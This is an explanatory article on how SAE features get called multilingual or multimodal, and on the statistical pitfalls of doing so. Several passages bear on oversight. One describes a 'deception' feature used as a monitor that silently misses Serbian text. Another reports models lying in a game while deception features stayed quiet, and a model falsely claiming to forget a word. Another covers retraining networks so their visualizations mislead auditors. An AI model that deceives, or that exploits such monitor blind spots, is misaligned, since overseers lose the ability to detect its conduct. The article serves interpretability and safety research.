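# Measurement pitfalls in multilingual and multimodal feature interpretation

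## What is being claimed when a feature is called multilingual or multimodal?

In interpretability research, a feature is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that researchers take to represent one concept or property, such as a particular bridge, a bug in a program, or deception. Researchers have catalogued millions of features in large language models. They often call the more striking ones multilingual, meaning that the feature responds to its concept in several languages, or multimodal, meaning that it responds to the concept in images as well as text.

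The terms "multilingual" and "multimodal" are easy to use loosely. A feature may be called multilingual whether it responds to a single Greek sentence about a bridge or to nearly every mention of that bridge in Greek. This difference matters much more to someone who wants to use a "deception" feature to monitor for lying in Serbian than to someone who is merely curious about a bridge feature.

### From text to features

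A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The list at a given layer is the model's internal activity on that token, and it can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Most work on features rests on two hypotheses about this space. The first is that concepts correspond to directions in it. The second, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. If both are right, researchers can't identify the concepts by reading the numbers one at a time, and they need a tool to find the directions.

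The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. It works in two steps. An encoder computes how strongly each feature is present on a token:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activity on the token, $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights and a learned offset for feature $i$, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The result $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's activation, and the feature fires when its activation is above zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity from the activations:

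$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. Training makes the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The left part penalises a bad reconstruction. The right part penalises activations, so most features stay at zero on any one token. A larger $\lambda$ keeps more features at zero but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

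As a toy example, suppose the activity has only two numbers, and a feature has encoder weights (0.8, 0.6), offset −0.5 and decoder direction (0.8, 0.6). Suppose also that no other feature fires and the decoder's offset is zero. On a token with activity (2.0, 1.5), the feature's activation is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.0. The decoder returns 2.0 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2), which has the same direction as the original activity but is somewhat smaller. A second token has activity (0.2, 0.15), the same direction at a tenth of the strength. The sum is now 0.16 + 0.09 − 0.5 = −0.25, which ReLU turns into zero, so the feature does not fire.

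Whether a feature fires depends on both the model and the autoencoder. If the strong token came from an English sentence and the weak one from its Serbian translation, a researcher who records only whether the feature fires would mark it "present" in English and "absent" in Serbian, even though the model's activations point in the same direction in both.

Newer autoencoders use different rules to decide when a feature fires. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes the JumpReLU autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, as setting to zero any activation below a threshold learned separately for each feature. TopK autoencoders for the Qwen and Llama models keep only the *k* largest activations on a token. A feature in a TopK autoencoder can therefore be set to zero just because *k* other features had larger activations.

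### What Anthropic claimed in 2024, and what it checked

The best-known claim about multilingual and multimodal features comes from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024). The team trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features fired per token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, so the features may leave up to 35% unexplained.

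The study reported that many of the features were multilingual and multimodal. Its main example was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, whose strongest activations in the text corpus were essentially all on references to the bridge. The researchers tried to establish two things about this feature and three others, which they chose because they were easy to interpret.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested its interpretations of features in Claude 3 Sonnet in two ways. The first test was for specificity, meaning that the concept is present when the feature fires. Claude 3 Opus graded roughly 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations fitted the interpretation well, and weaker ones fitted it less well. The second test was for influence on behaviour, and it used steering, which means changing a feature's activation while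 the model runs. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature was held at ten times its maximum, Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge.

Sensitivity, the converse of specificity, is whether a feature fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had difficulty assessing it. They wrote that text about a concept is hard to generate without bias, and that a feature may stand for something narrower than its examples suggest, in which case it will not respond reliably to text chosen to match the interpretation. Instead, they ran what they called a "basic check". They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages, removed any English in parentheses, and looked at which features fired. The printed examples are in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and in each one the Golden Gate Bridge feature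 had the highest average activation of any feature.

This is a real result. Foreign-language articles often give the English name in parentheses, so a feature that recognised only that name would have passed the test if the parenthetical text had been left in. The Japanese, Korean and Greek sentences respell "Golden Gate" phonetically, but the Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese ones translate it, so the feature cannot be matching only the sound of the name.

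The evidence is also only six sentences about one landmark, one per language. In a random sample of six such sentences, a feature that fired on only 60% of them overall would still fire on all six about one time in twenty (0.6^6 ≈ 0.047). These six are not a random sample, because each is the opening sentence of an encyclopaedia article. Such a sentence names and defines its subject, which makes it about the easiest sentence on the subject to pick.

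The image claim also rests on examples of firing. The autoencoder's training data contained no images, yet the bridge feature fired on pictures of the bridge, and a feature for backdoors in software fired on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. Templeton and colleagues cautiously counted this surprising result as grounds for optimism about how far features generalise. They also found that some features fired strongly on many images, whatever the images showed. To find the features relevant to a picture of the bridge, they first discarded those that also fired on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature then ranked first. As with the Wikipedia sentences, there is no count of relevant pictures on which the feature did not fire.

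In a summary of later work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic made a broader but qualified claim, that Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages". It based this on translating simple sentences and tracing the overlap in how the model processes them.

### Four claims in one word

"This feature is multilingual" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

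- *Some firing*: the feature fires on at least some examples of its concept in another language.
- *Reliable firing*: it fires on most examples of the concept in that language.
- *Exclusive firing*: when it fires in that language, the concept is nearly always there.
- *Same role*: the model uses the feature for the same purpose in both languages, so that changing its activation changes the output in the same way.

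The Wikipedia check establishes some firing for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but it is only weak evidence of reliable firing. It is no evidence of exclusive firing because it included no sentences about other things. The steering conversations printed in the 2024 study are in English, so they don't show whether the feature plays the same role in another language. The same four meanings apply to "multimodal", with pictures in place of the other language.

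These distinctions matter because the four properties do not always occur together, even within one language. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts on which a feature fired, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of the new ones made the feature fire. The features came from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

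Most of the misses were real failures of the feature to fire, not the result of poorly imitated texts. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples. The misses affected a minority of the interpretable features, about 6%, but the researchers had already excluded rare features and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples. The test did not vary the language, and doing so can only make reliable firing harder.

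A label can also err in the other direction, by being broader than the feature. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores the fit between a feature and its label in four ways, because a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the rest. In one example, a feature labeled "belt" responds to the phrase "under someone's belt". The label looks fine in natural text, since the passages that activate the feature most strongly do contain the word "belt". But sentences written to match the label, about belts in general, do not activate it. Two of the other scores measure whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept and whether steering the feature makes the model produce more of it. The first corresponds closely to exclusive firing, and the second to the feature's role within one language.

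The gap between firing and role predates sparse autoencoders. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) distinguished information that a model merely encodes from information that it uses. They tested 300 of the highest-scoring explanations that GPT-4 had written for single neurons in the much older GPT-2 XL. The neurons fired on 64% of the test strings that fit their explanations, and only half of the strings that made them fire fit the explanations. When the researchers replaced a neuron's value with the one it took on a different input, the output showed little or none of the effect that the explanation predicted.

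The bridge experiment shows that features do better than that, but how strongly a feature fires is still a poor guide to how much it affects the answer. In one example, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off the active features one at a time. Only three of the ten most strongly active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most.

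### Counting hits and misses

The measures that the rest of the subject relies on are all based on counting. In an example with invented numbers, a feature labelled "deception" is tested on 1,000 English texts and their Serbian translations, of which 100 in each language contain deception. A feature fires on tokens, so counting texts requires a rule that combines a text's token activations into one value, which is called pooling. The rule here takes the maximum, so a text counts as a hit if the feature fires on any of its tokens.

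| | English: fires | English: silent | Serbian: fires | Serbian: silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception present | 90 | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Deception absent | 10 | 890 | 5 | 895 |

Specificity is how often the concept is present when the feature fires. In English that is 90 of 100 texts, or 90%, and in Serbian 45 of 50, also 90%. (Medical statistics uses the same word for something else, the share of negatives that a test correctly leaves alone. What interpretability researchers call specificity, most statisticians would call precision.)

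Sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the concept is present. Here it is 90 of 100 in English and 45 of 100 in Serbian. The miss rate is one minus the sensitivity, which is 10% in English and 55% in Serbian.

The firing rate is the share of inputs on which the feature fires, whatever those inputs contain. The feature fires on 100 of 1,000 English texts, so its firing rate is 10% in English, compared with 5% in Serbian. Researchers also compute the rate over tokens, which gives a very different number. If every text has 50 tokens and the feature fires on two tokens in each text that activates it, the English firing rate is 200 of 50,000 tokens, or 0.4%.

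By these counts, the feature sometimes fires in Serbian, and its firing is fairly exclusive but not reliable. The table does not show whether the feature plays the same role in the model.

Specificity also depends on how common the concept is in the test set. Suppose deception appears in only 10 of 1,000 English texts and the feature behaves as before. It fires on 9 of those 10 and, at the old false alarm rate (10 in 900), on 11 of the other 990. Specificity drops from 90% to 45%. A test set with many examples of the concept will therefore overstate the specificity of a feature meant to detect something rare.

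Jaccard overlap counts features, while the other measures count texts. For two inputs, it is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one. In the table, the "deception" feature fires on some deceptive texts in English but not in Serbian. If one such text activates 20 features in English and 16 in Serbian, with 12 active in both, the overlap is 12 / (20 + 16 − 12) = 12/24 = 0.50. If the "deception" feature had also fired on the Serbian version, the overlap would have been only slightly higher, at 13/24, or 0.54. A high overlap shows that two texts share many of their active features, but not whether they share a particular one.

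The score also depends on things other than language, such as the length of the text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), whose results the company asks readers to treat as preliminary, reported that overlap between translated texts rises with length. In paired English and French paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped more than the first, while unrelated sentences showed the opposite pattern. The researchers interpreted this as the model building a richer representation as it reads. Whatever the cause, overlap measured on short sentences is not comparable with overlap measured on long passages.

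### When the feature is an alarm

Suppose a company uses the feature in the table to monitor a model, and a reviewer reads every text that triggers it. In English, 90 of 100 alarms are justified. In Serbian, 45 of 50 are, so the alarms look equally trustworthy in both languages. But the feature has missed 55 of the 100 deceptive Serbian texts, and the reviewer has no reason to suspect this because they only see texts that trigger an alarm. They might even take the lower number of alarms as a sign that deception is rarer in Serbian. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) raises the same worry about a "deception" feature that works in English, weakens in Russian and weakens further in Serbian written in Cyrillic, none of which is indicated by its label.

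The table's first column is also ambiguous. "Deception present" could mean that the text is about deception, as a spy novel is, or that the model is deceiving somebody as it writes. Templeton and colleagues warned readers of their own study that knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world are different things. A model trained on many stories of betrayal will plausibly have features for betrayal, and such a feature can fire while the model honestly summarises one of those stories.

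A feature's failure to fire isn't conclusive either. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a game that rewarded lying and found that features automatically labeled as related to deception rarely fired during the lies, though the samples were small and the paper describes its findings as preliminary. In a related case from the 2024 study, researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, although its architecture does not allow this. Among the features active just before the false answer, the researchers noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they turned it up, Claude admitted that it could not forget the word and gave it.

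## What do a feature's strongest activations leave out?

To learn what a feature represents, researchers usually start with the texts that activate it most strongly. They run the model and its autoencoder over a large corpus, record the feature's activation on every token, and list the passages with the highest maximum activation. Templeton and colleagues took the printed examples for their Claude features from the top 20. Many projects have a language model write the feature's label from such a list.

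A list of the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly can leave out nearly all the passages where it fires. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 will fire 10,000 times in a corpus of 100 million tokens. If each firing falls in a different passage, the list shows only the strongest 0.2%.

### Which feature, which examples, which languages

A list of a feature's strongest activations is selective in three ways. Someone chose the feature, the list includes only the strongest examples, and the corpus was probably mostly English.

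Templeton and colleagues warned that their four easily interpreted example features were not representative, and they linked each one to a larger random sample of its activations. They also graded a random selection of features and found them more specific than the model's neurons.

When a researcher searches many features, some can match by chance. Suppose a researcher searches a million features for one that fires on a Greek, a Korean and a Russian sentence about lying. If each unrelated feature has an independent 1% chance of firing on each sentence, the expected number that fire on all three is 1,000,000 × 0.01³ = 1. The search will therefore turn up one "multilingual deception feature" on average, even if the model has none.

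Assuming the checks are independent probably understates the number of false finds. A feature that fires on the Greek sentence because of its punctuation may well fire on the Korean one too. If passing the first check raises the chance of passing each of the others to 10%, the expected number of false finds rises from 1 to 100.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first on all six foreign-language sentences, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance. About 65% of the features in the 34-million dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, but that still leaves roughly 12 million that could have ranked first each time. Accidental matches are a problem for looser searches, in which a feature passes if it fires at all and the researcher reports whatever turns up. Under the original assumptions, testing on three new sentences, chosen after the feature was found, would cut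 the expected number of accidental matches from 1 to 0.000001.

A feature's strongest activations can all be in English simply because most of the corpus is in English. Suppose that 99.75% of the passages about a concept are in English and 0.25% are in Serbian, and that the feature responds equally strongly in both languages. The probability that a top-20 list contains no Serbian passages is 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 0.95. A feature that worked only in English would always produce an all-English list, so the list barely helps to tell the two features apart. A researcher would need about the top 1,200 passages for a 95% chance of seeing even one in Serbian.

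An all-English list is more informative when other languages make up more of the corpus. If they account for 10% of the relevant passages, a feature that responds equally to every language produces an all-English top 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Such a list is therefore some evidence that the feature favours English over the other languages as a group, but it is still almost no evidence about Serbian. If the feature fires reliably in Serbian but slightly more weakly than in English, Serbian will be even rarer among the top activations.

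### One neuron, three meanings

Changing the corpus can change what a unit seems to mean, even when all the text is in English. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that activated it most strongly followed a different pattern in each of three corpora, and any one of these patterns would have supported a confident label. The top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event. In those from novels, somebody was taking an object out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase.

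The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT to see whether this was a fluke. They collected the ten most strongly activating sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons. As controls, they did the same for 33 random directions in BERT's activity and drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

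Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists and in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were real properties of the lists. But the patterns changed from corpus to corpus, and neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

The random directions are the more worrying control. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the lists for these directions, though nobody had reason to think the directions meant anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction will resemble one another. Each of the four corpora also occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Changing the corpus therefore changes which cluster is at the far end.

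Within any one corpus, 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs in BERT showed a steady trend, with the word becoming consistently more common or consistently less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages used for question answering.

These results come from single neurons in a small, old model. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, so the numbers do not apply to Claude's features. The warning about method still applies, because a top-ten list drawn from a Serbian corpus, like one from any other corpus, will probably show some clear pattern whether or not the feature means the same thing in Serbian as in English.

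### The bridge feature at its median

A feature's strongest activations can also give a poor idea of its ordinary ones. Templeton and colleagues published charts of how well text fitted the Golden Gate label at each level of activation. One critic pointed out that text at the feature's median activation scored as irrelevant to the bridge under Anthropic's own rubric. Most activations are weak, so the text at the median can be irrelevant even though the text at the strongest activations fits the label extremely well.

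Templeton and colleagues themselves noted that the feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. They suggested that the model might use activation strength to represent its confidence, or that the feature might respond weakly to related ideas. They also suggested that the autoencoder might have separated the features imperfectly, or that the label might be slightly wrong.

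Features in other models also match their apparent topic less closely at lower activations. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature in a news classifier whose strongest activations concern nuclear weapons, while weaker ones concern international conflict more broadly. Another feature's strongest activations concern the Space Shuttle, but only some of its weaker ones concern spacecraft at all.

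The 2024 study gives two replies to the criticism. One is that the largest activations have the most effect on what the model does. The other is that very weak activations probably mean little, and rounding those below some threshold down to zero makes a feature more specific without making the reconstruction much worse.

An invented example shows why both replies have merit. Suppose a feature fires 1,000 times, 900 times with activation 0.5 and 100 times with activation 8. The median firing is weak. But if the feature's direction has length 1 and the reconstruction is otherwise exact, setting an activation to zero adds its square to the squared error. Removing the 900 weak firings adds 900 × 0.25 = 225, and removing the 100 strong ones adds 100 × 64 = 6,400. A threshold of 1 would remove 90% of the firings but add less than 4% of the error that removing the strong firings would add.

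This is a reasonable but incomplete defence of calling the feature a Golden Gate Bridge feature. Later layers may still use the weak activations in combination with other features, and a label based on the strong activations will not describe that use.

The threshold can also hide a feature's responses to other languages. If the feature activates at 8 on English text about the bridge but only 0.8 on Serbian text, the threshold of 1 removes every Serbian activation along with the noise. The feature then looks cleaner but also appears to respond only to English.

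### When somebody rigs the list

Even an accurate list of a feature's strongest activations guarantees very little about its other activations. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for feature visualization, which searches for the image that makes a unit in a network respond most. An observer might know which images produce a unit's highest and lowest responses, and the values of those responses. For neural networks in general, no method of using this information is guaranteed to predict the unit's other responses better than guessing the midpoint between those two values.

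Two imaginary units can have the same extremes but respond differently in between. Suppose both give 0 for a black image and 1 for a white one, but the first stays near 0 until the image is almost white, while the second jumps to nearly 1 as soon as the image is slightly grey. For a mid-grey image, the first gives about 0 and the second about 1. A guess based only on the extremes would have to be the same for both units. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by about 0.5 for each, and any other guess is worse for one of them.

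A top-20 list from a corpus has the same weakness. Two features can share their 20 strongest passages and differ on everything else, provided that no other passage activates either feature more strongly than the twentieth. The proof concerns only what is guaranteed and does not show how often ordinary features differ in this way.

Someone who controls a model can make a unit's visualization misleading. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to an image classifier so that one unit responded to feathers in photographs, but its visualization showed a donut. The circuit worked by detecting whether the input was a photograph or a generated image. When they altered the visualizations of the whole last layer this way, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

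Lists of real photographs, which are closer to what language-model researchers use, can be manipulated too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained AlexNet, an older image classifier, to keep its answers the same while driving each channel's activation on its top ten images towards zero. (A channel is a group of units that apply the same filter across an image.) In the fifth-layer channels they displayed, the top images were almost entirely replaced, and the model's accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

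In another version, they pushed 100 photographs of goldfish towards the top of every channel's ranking in the layer. For many channels, goldfish made up some or all of the top ten images. But the rank correlation between a channel's old and new rankings was still 0.65 on average, where 1 would mean no change. Anyone who looked only at the top images would have thought that many channels had become goldfish detectors, although most images stayed in much the same order.

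Nanfack and colleagues also made a biased model look fairer. They retrained AlexNet so that 200 human-related neurons would respond more evenly to images of men and women. For one of these neurons, the gender balance of the 30 most strongly activating images almost doubled, but the bias in the model's classifications barely changed.

The computer-generated visualizations hardly changed in the tests where the top photographs did, so an auditor who compared the two might have noticed the mismatch. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) presents an attack that changes both at once.

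All these manipulations required someone with access to the model's weights and a reason to deceive. They are a serious problem for a regulator inspecting a model supplied by its developer. They are not evidence that anyone has tampered with the published features of language models. The manipulated networks were image classifiers without sparse autoencoders.

### Does sampling more widely change the interpretation?

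One remedy is to look at weaker activations as well. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps, using more than 500 features from Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they showed a language model 40 passages on which the feature fired and had it write a label. The passages were either those with the strongest activations, a random sample of all firings, or a sample with equal numbers from each level of activation.

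A second language model then received the label and 200 passages, and had to pick out the ones on which the feature fired. The feature was active on 100 of the passages, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and inactive on the other 100. The researchers call this test detection. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Passages used to write the label | Median over all features | "Buffer" feature | "Food" feature |
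|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activations | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Random sample of firings | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.54 |

The typical gain is only two points, and equal sampling across levels gave the same 0.74. On a related test of whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature, the median rose from 0.73 with top examples to 0.76 with random ones and 0.77 with equal sampling. On a third test, which compares the label with the passages by text similarity, top examples did slightly better than either alternative. The choice of examples therefore makes little difference to how well the label scores for the typical English feature.

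Weak activations include cases that the strongest ones miss, but they also add noise. Paulo and colleagues describe two features in detail, and each shows one of these effects. From the strongest passages, the language model labelled the first feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. A random sample showed that the feature also fires on "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The second feature's strongest passages were clearly about food and leftovers, but with the random sample the model produced a vague label about prepositions, articles and possession, which was barely better than guessing.

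Labels written from the passages that activated a feature most strongly tended to be more specific and less sensitive, and their accuracy fell faster as activations weakened. Testing only on those passages would have hidden this.

Labels can also miss many firings in multilingual work. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, had a language model label features that fire mainly in one of 15 languages. When a judge used the labels to predict when features would fire, 85% of the firings it predicted were correct on average, but it found only 64% of the actual firings.

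More recent studies often mix strong and weak examples, or at least test on both. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes each label from up to ten of the strongest examples plus five from each quarter of the activation distribution, then tests the label on separate articles. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still writes labels from strong examples but has the judge rank three passages from different activation levels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples at several high levels, groups similar passages and writes a label for each group. This should help with features that have several meanings, but it leaves the weakest activations unexamined.

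Describing a feature from texts written to activate it strongly seems to miss more of what it responds to than describing it from corpus passages. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) trained a model to write such texts and based feature descriptions on them. The descriptions covered only 38% of the held-out passages on which the feature fired, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. The generated texts were also less varied.

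The random draw of examples may matter more than any of these recipes. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When they changed only the draw of examples, stable differences between features accounted for 18% of the variation in detection scores in Pythia and 7% in Apertus. When they changed only the wording of the labels, the figures were 82% and 93%. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict.

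This fits with the small average effects that Paulo and colleagues found, because individual features' scores can change a lot while the average barely changes. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. The labels also remained similar by automatic measures, so much of the instability may come from the passages used for testing. Van der Ben and colleagues had only 320,000 tokens per corpus, compared with 10 million in the earlier study, which may have made their scores noisier. Still, a researcher who scores many candidates once and keeps the best "deception" feature should expect a different feature to score best next time.

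None of these comparisons tested the effect of balancing the corpus by language, and sampling across activation levels does not balance it. If 0.25% of a feature's firings are in Serbian, about 90% of random samples of 40 firings will contain no Serbian passages.

Balancing the corpus across languages helps a lot, but a single short list is still unreliable. Suppose a feature responds equally in 15 languages and each supplies an equal share of the passages. A given language will be missing from the top 20 about a quarter of the time, since (14/15)²⁰ ≈ 0.25, so on average almost four of the 15 will not appear. Separate lists for each language solve this, as long as the activation values are printed beside the passages, because Serbian, for example, will have a top 20 even if the feature barely fires in it.

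## Do labels written from mostly English examples hold in other languages?

People who use a catalogue of features usually search the labels and rarely read the example passages. A language model usually writes a label such as "deception" by reading a few dozen passages and describing what they have in common, a procedure called auto-interpretation. If all those passages were in English, the label is based on no evidence about how the feature behaves in Serbian.

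### From example passages to a score

Andrylie and colleagues used a typical pipeline. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, over a corpus in 256-token stretches and stored its feature activations. For each feature, they took the 40 passages with the strongest activations, cut each to the activating token and 32 tokens of context, and asked GPT-4.1 to describe the pattern.

A language model then tested the label on 100 new passages, 50 on which the feature fires and 50 on which it does not. One test was detection, as in Paulo and colleagues' study. In the other, called fuzzing, the model saw some words highlighted and decided whether the feature fires on them. Fuzzing can expose a label that picks out the right passages for the wrong reason, such as "deception" for a feature that fires on the names of spies. Median scores were 75% for detection and 76% for fuzzing.

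Suppose the judge answers "fires" for 32 of the 50 firing passages and for 6 of the 50 silent ones. It is then correct on 32 + 44 = 76 of the 100 passages, which is close to the typical score, but the label has accounted for only 64% of the firings.

### A perfect score and a total failure

Both tests select passages by whether the feature fired on them, half where it did and half where it did not. To find a miss rate, a researcher has to instead collect passages that contain the concept and count those on which the feature does not fire. The two procedures can give very different results.

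Suppose one passage in 1,000 in a corpus is about deception, and 0.25% of those passages are in Serbian and the rest in English. A feature labelled "deception" fires on all the English ones and none of the Serbian ones. A detection test draws 100 passages on which the feature fires, all of them in English and about deception, and the judge gets them all right. It also draws 100 random passages on which the feature doesn't fire. Each of these has a chance of about 0.001 × 0.0025, or 2.5 in a million, of being a Serbian passage about deception, so only about one test in 4,000 will include such a passage. In the rest, the label scores 100%, even though the feature misses every Serbian passage about deception. When a test does include one, the judge's mistake lowers the score by only half a percentage point.

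A multilingual corpus does not solve this by itself. If the same corpus were divided equally among 15 languages and the feature still fired only in English, it would miss 14 of every 15 passages about deception. But those passages would still be rare, so 100 random passages where the feature does not fire would contain 0.09 of them on average. About nine tests in ten would include none, and in those tests the label would again score 100%.

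### Which texts did the labeler read?

The best test of this problem uses labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features. The labels describe features from Google's Gemma Scope 2 collection, but it is unclear from the documentation which texts they were based on.

For the base version of Gemma-3-27B, Neuronpedia's feature pages list 392,802 passages of 256 tokens, about 100 million tokens in all, from a version of the Pile, a large and overwhelmingly English collection. For the version trained to follow instructions, they list 238,145 passages of 512 tokens from "lmsys + oasst1", apparently two collections of chatbot conversations mostly in English and a few other widely spoken languages. The examples shown for each model come from its listed corpus. The labeler presumably read passages from the same corpus, but the pages do not confirm this.

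One feature at layer 40 has the label ["here in different languages"], so some of the labeler's passages were evidently not in English. When the passages include several languages, the label can therefore mention them, at least for a pattern as simple as one word in translation. Neuronpedia lists no detection or fuzzing score for this label.

A feature's label also depends on the labelling method. Neuronpedia lists three labels for one feature from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The same Gemini model wrote all three using different procedures. Two are about a punctuation mark, and the third is "split text exposition".

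### The same sentences in Serbian

Karne tested such labels on Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin script. A fixed letter-for-letter rule converts one script into the other. The study took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a benchmark of professionally translated news, educational and travel text, in English, Russian and Serbian, with the Serbian in both scripts. Each sentence also had a paraphrase in every version, which native speakers checked.

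The study ran these texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which of 16,384 features fired on the last token of each sentence. It kept a feature for a given sentence only if the feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The two texts differ in language, alphabet and wording, so a feature that fires on both is probably responding to something in their meaning. Karne then fetched each remaining feature's label and had another language model discard labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language. At layer 53, the deepest of the four for which Neuronpedia had labels, this left 555 features and 1,392 feature-sentence pairs.

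For each pair, Karne checked whether the feature also fired on the other versions of the sentence. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. The table gives the share of pairs in which the feature did not fire.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Serbian average | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
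|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 21.0% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 21.5% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 24.1% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 30.1% | 1.35 |

In deeper layers, the features miss English less often and Serbian more often. At layer 16, the miss rates for the two Serbian alphabets are indistinguishable (the 95% interval for their ratio runs from 0.91 to 1.12). By layer 53, the features miss Cyrillic about a third more often than Latin, with an interval of 1.23 to 1.48, and they miss Cyrillic more often in every topic group. The Cyrillic and Latin texts have the same words in the same order, so meaning cannot explain the difference.

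The pattern also appears in smaller Gemma models, where the Serbian gap is larger. Gemini wrote the labels for all three models compared here. At the deepest layer tested, the average Serbian miss rate was 54% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 33% for the 12-billion one and 26% for the 27-billion one. This is some evidence that larger models do better, although all three belong to one family.

### Four times as many misses, or twice as many?

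Karne's headline figure is that features miss Serbian up to four times as often as they miss rewordings within a language. That ratio compares a 30.1% miss rate for Serbian at layer 53 with 7.3% for English rewordings. Against the 15.4% rate for Russian rewordings, the ratio is about two. At layer 16, the same ratios are only 1.4 and 1.3. The gap also looks smaller when hits are counted instead of misses, since the layer 53 features fired on 93% of the English paraphrases and 70% of the Serbian sentences.

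Seventy percent is still high, given that the same features fired on only about 4% of unrelated Serbian sentences. Most of their response to the content therefore carried over. A researcher could fairly cite this as evidence that the model shares features between languages, but anyone relying on one of these features as an alarm would be right to worry about the other 30%.

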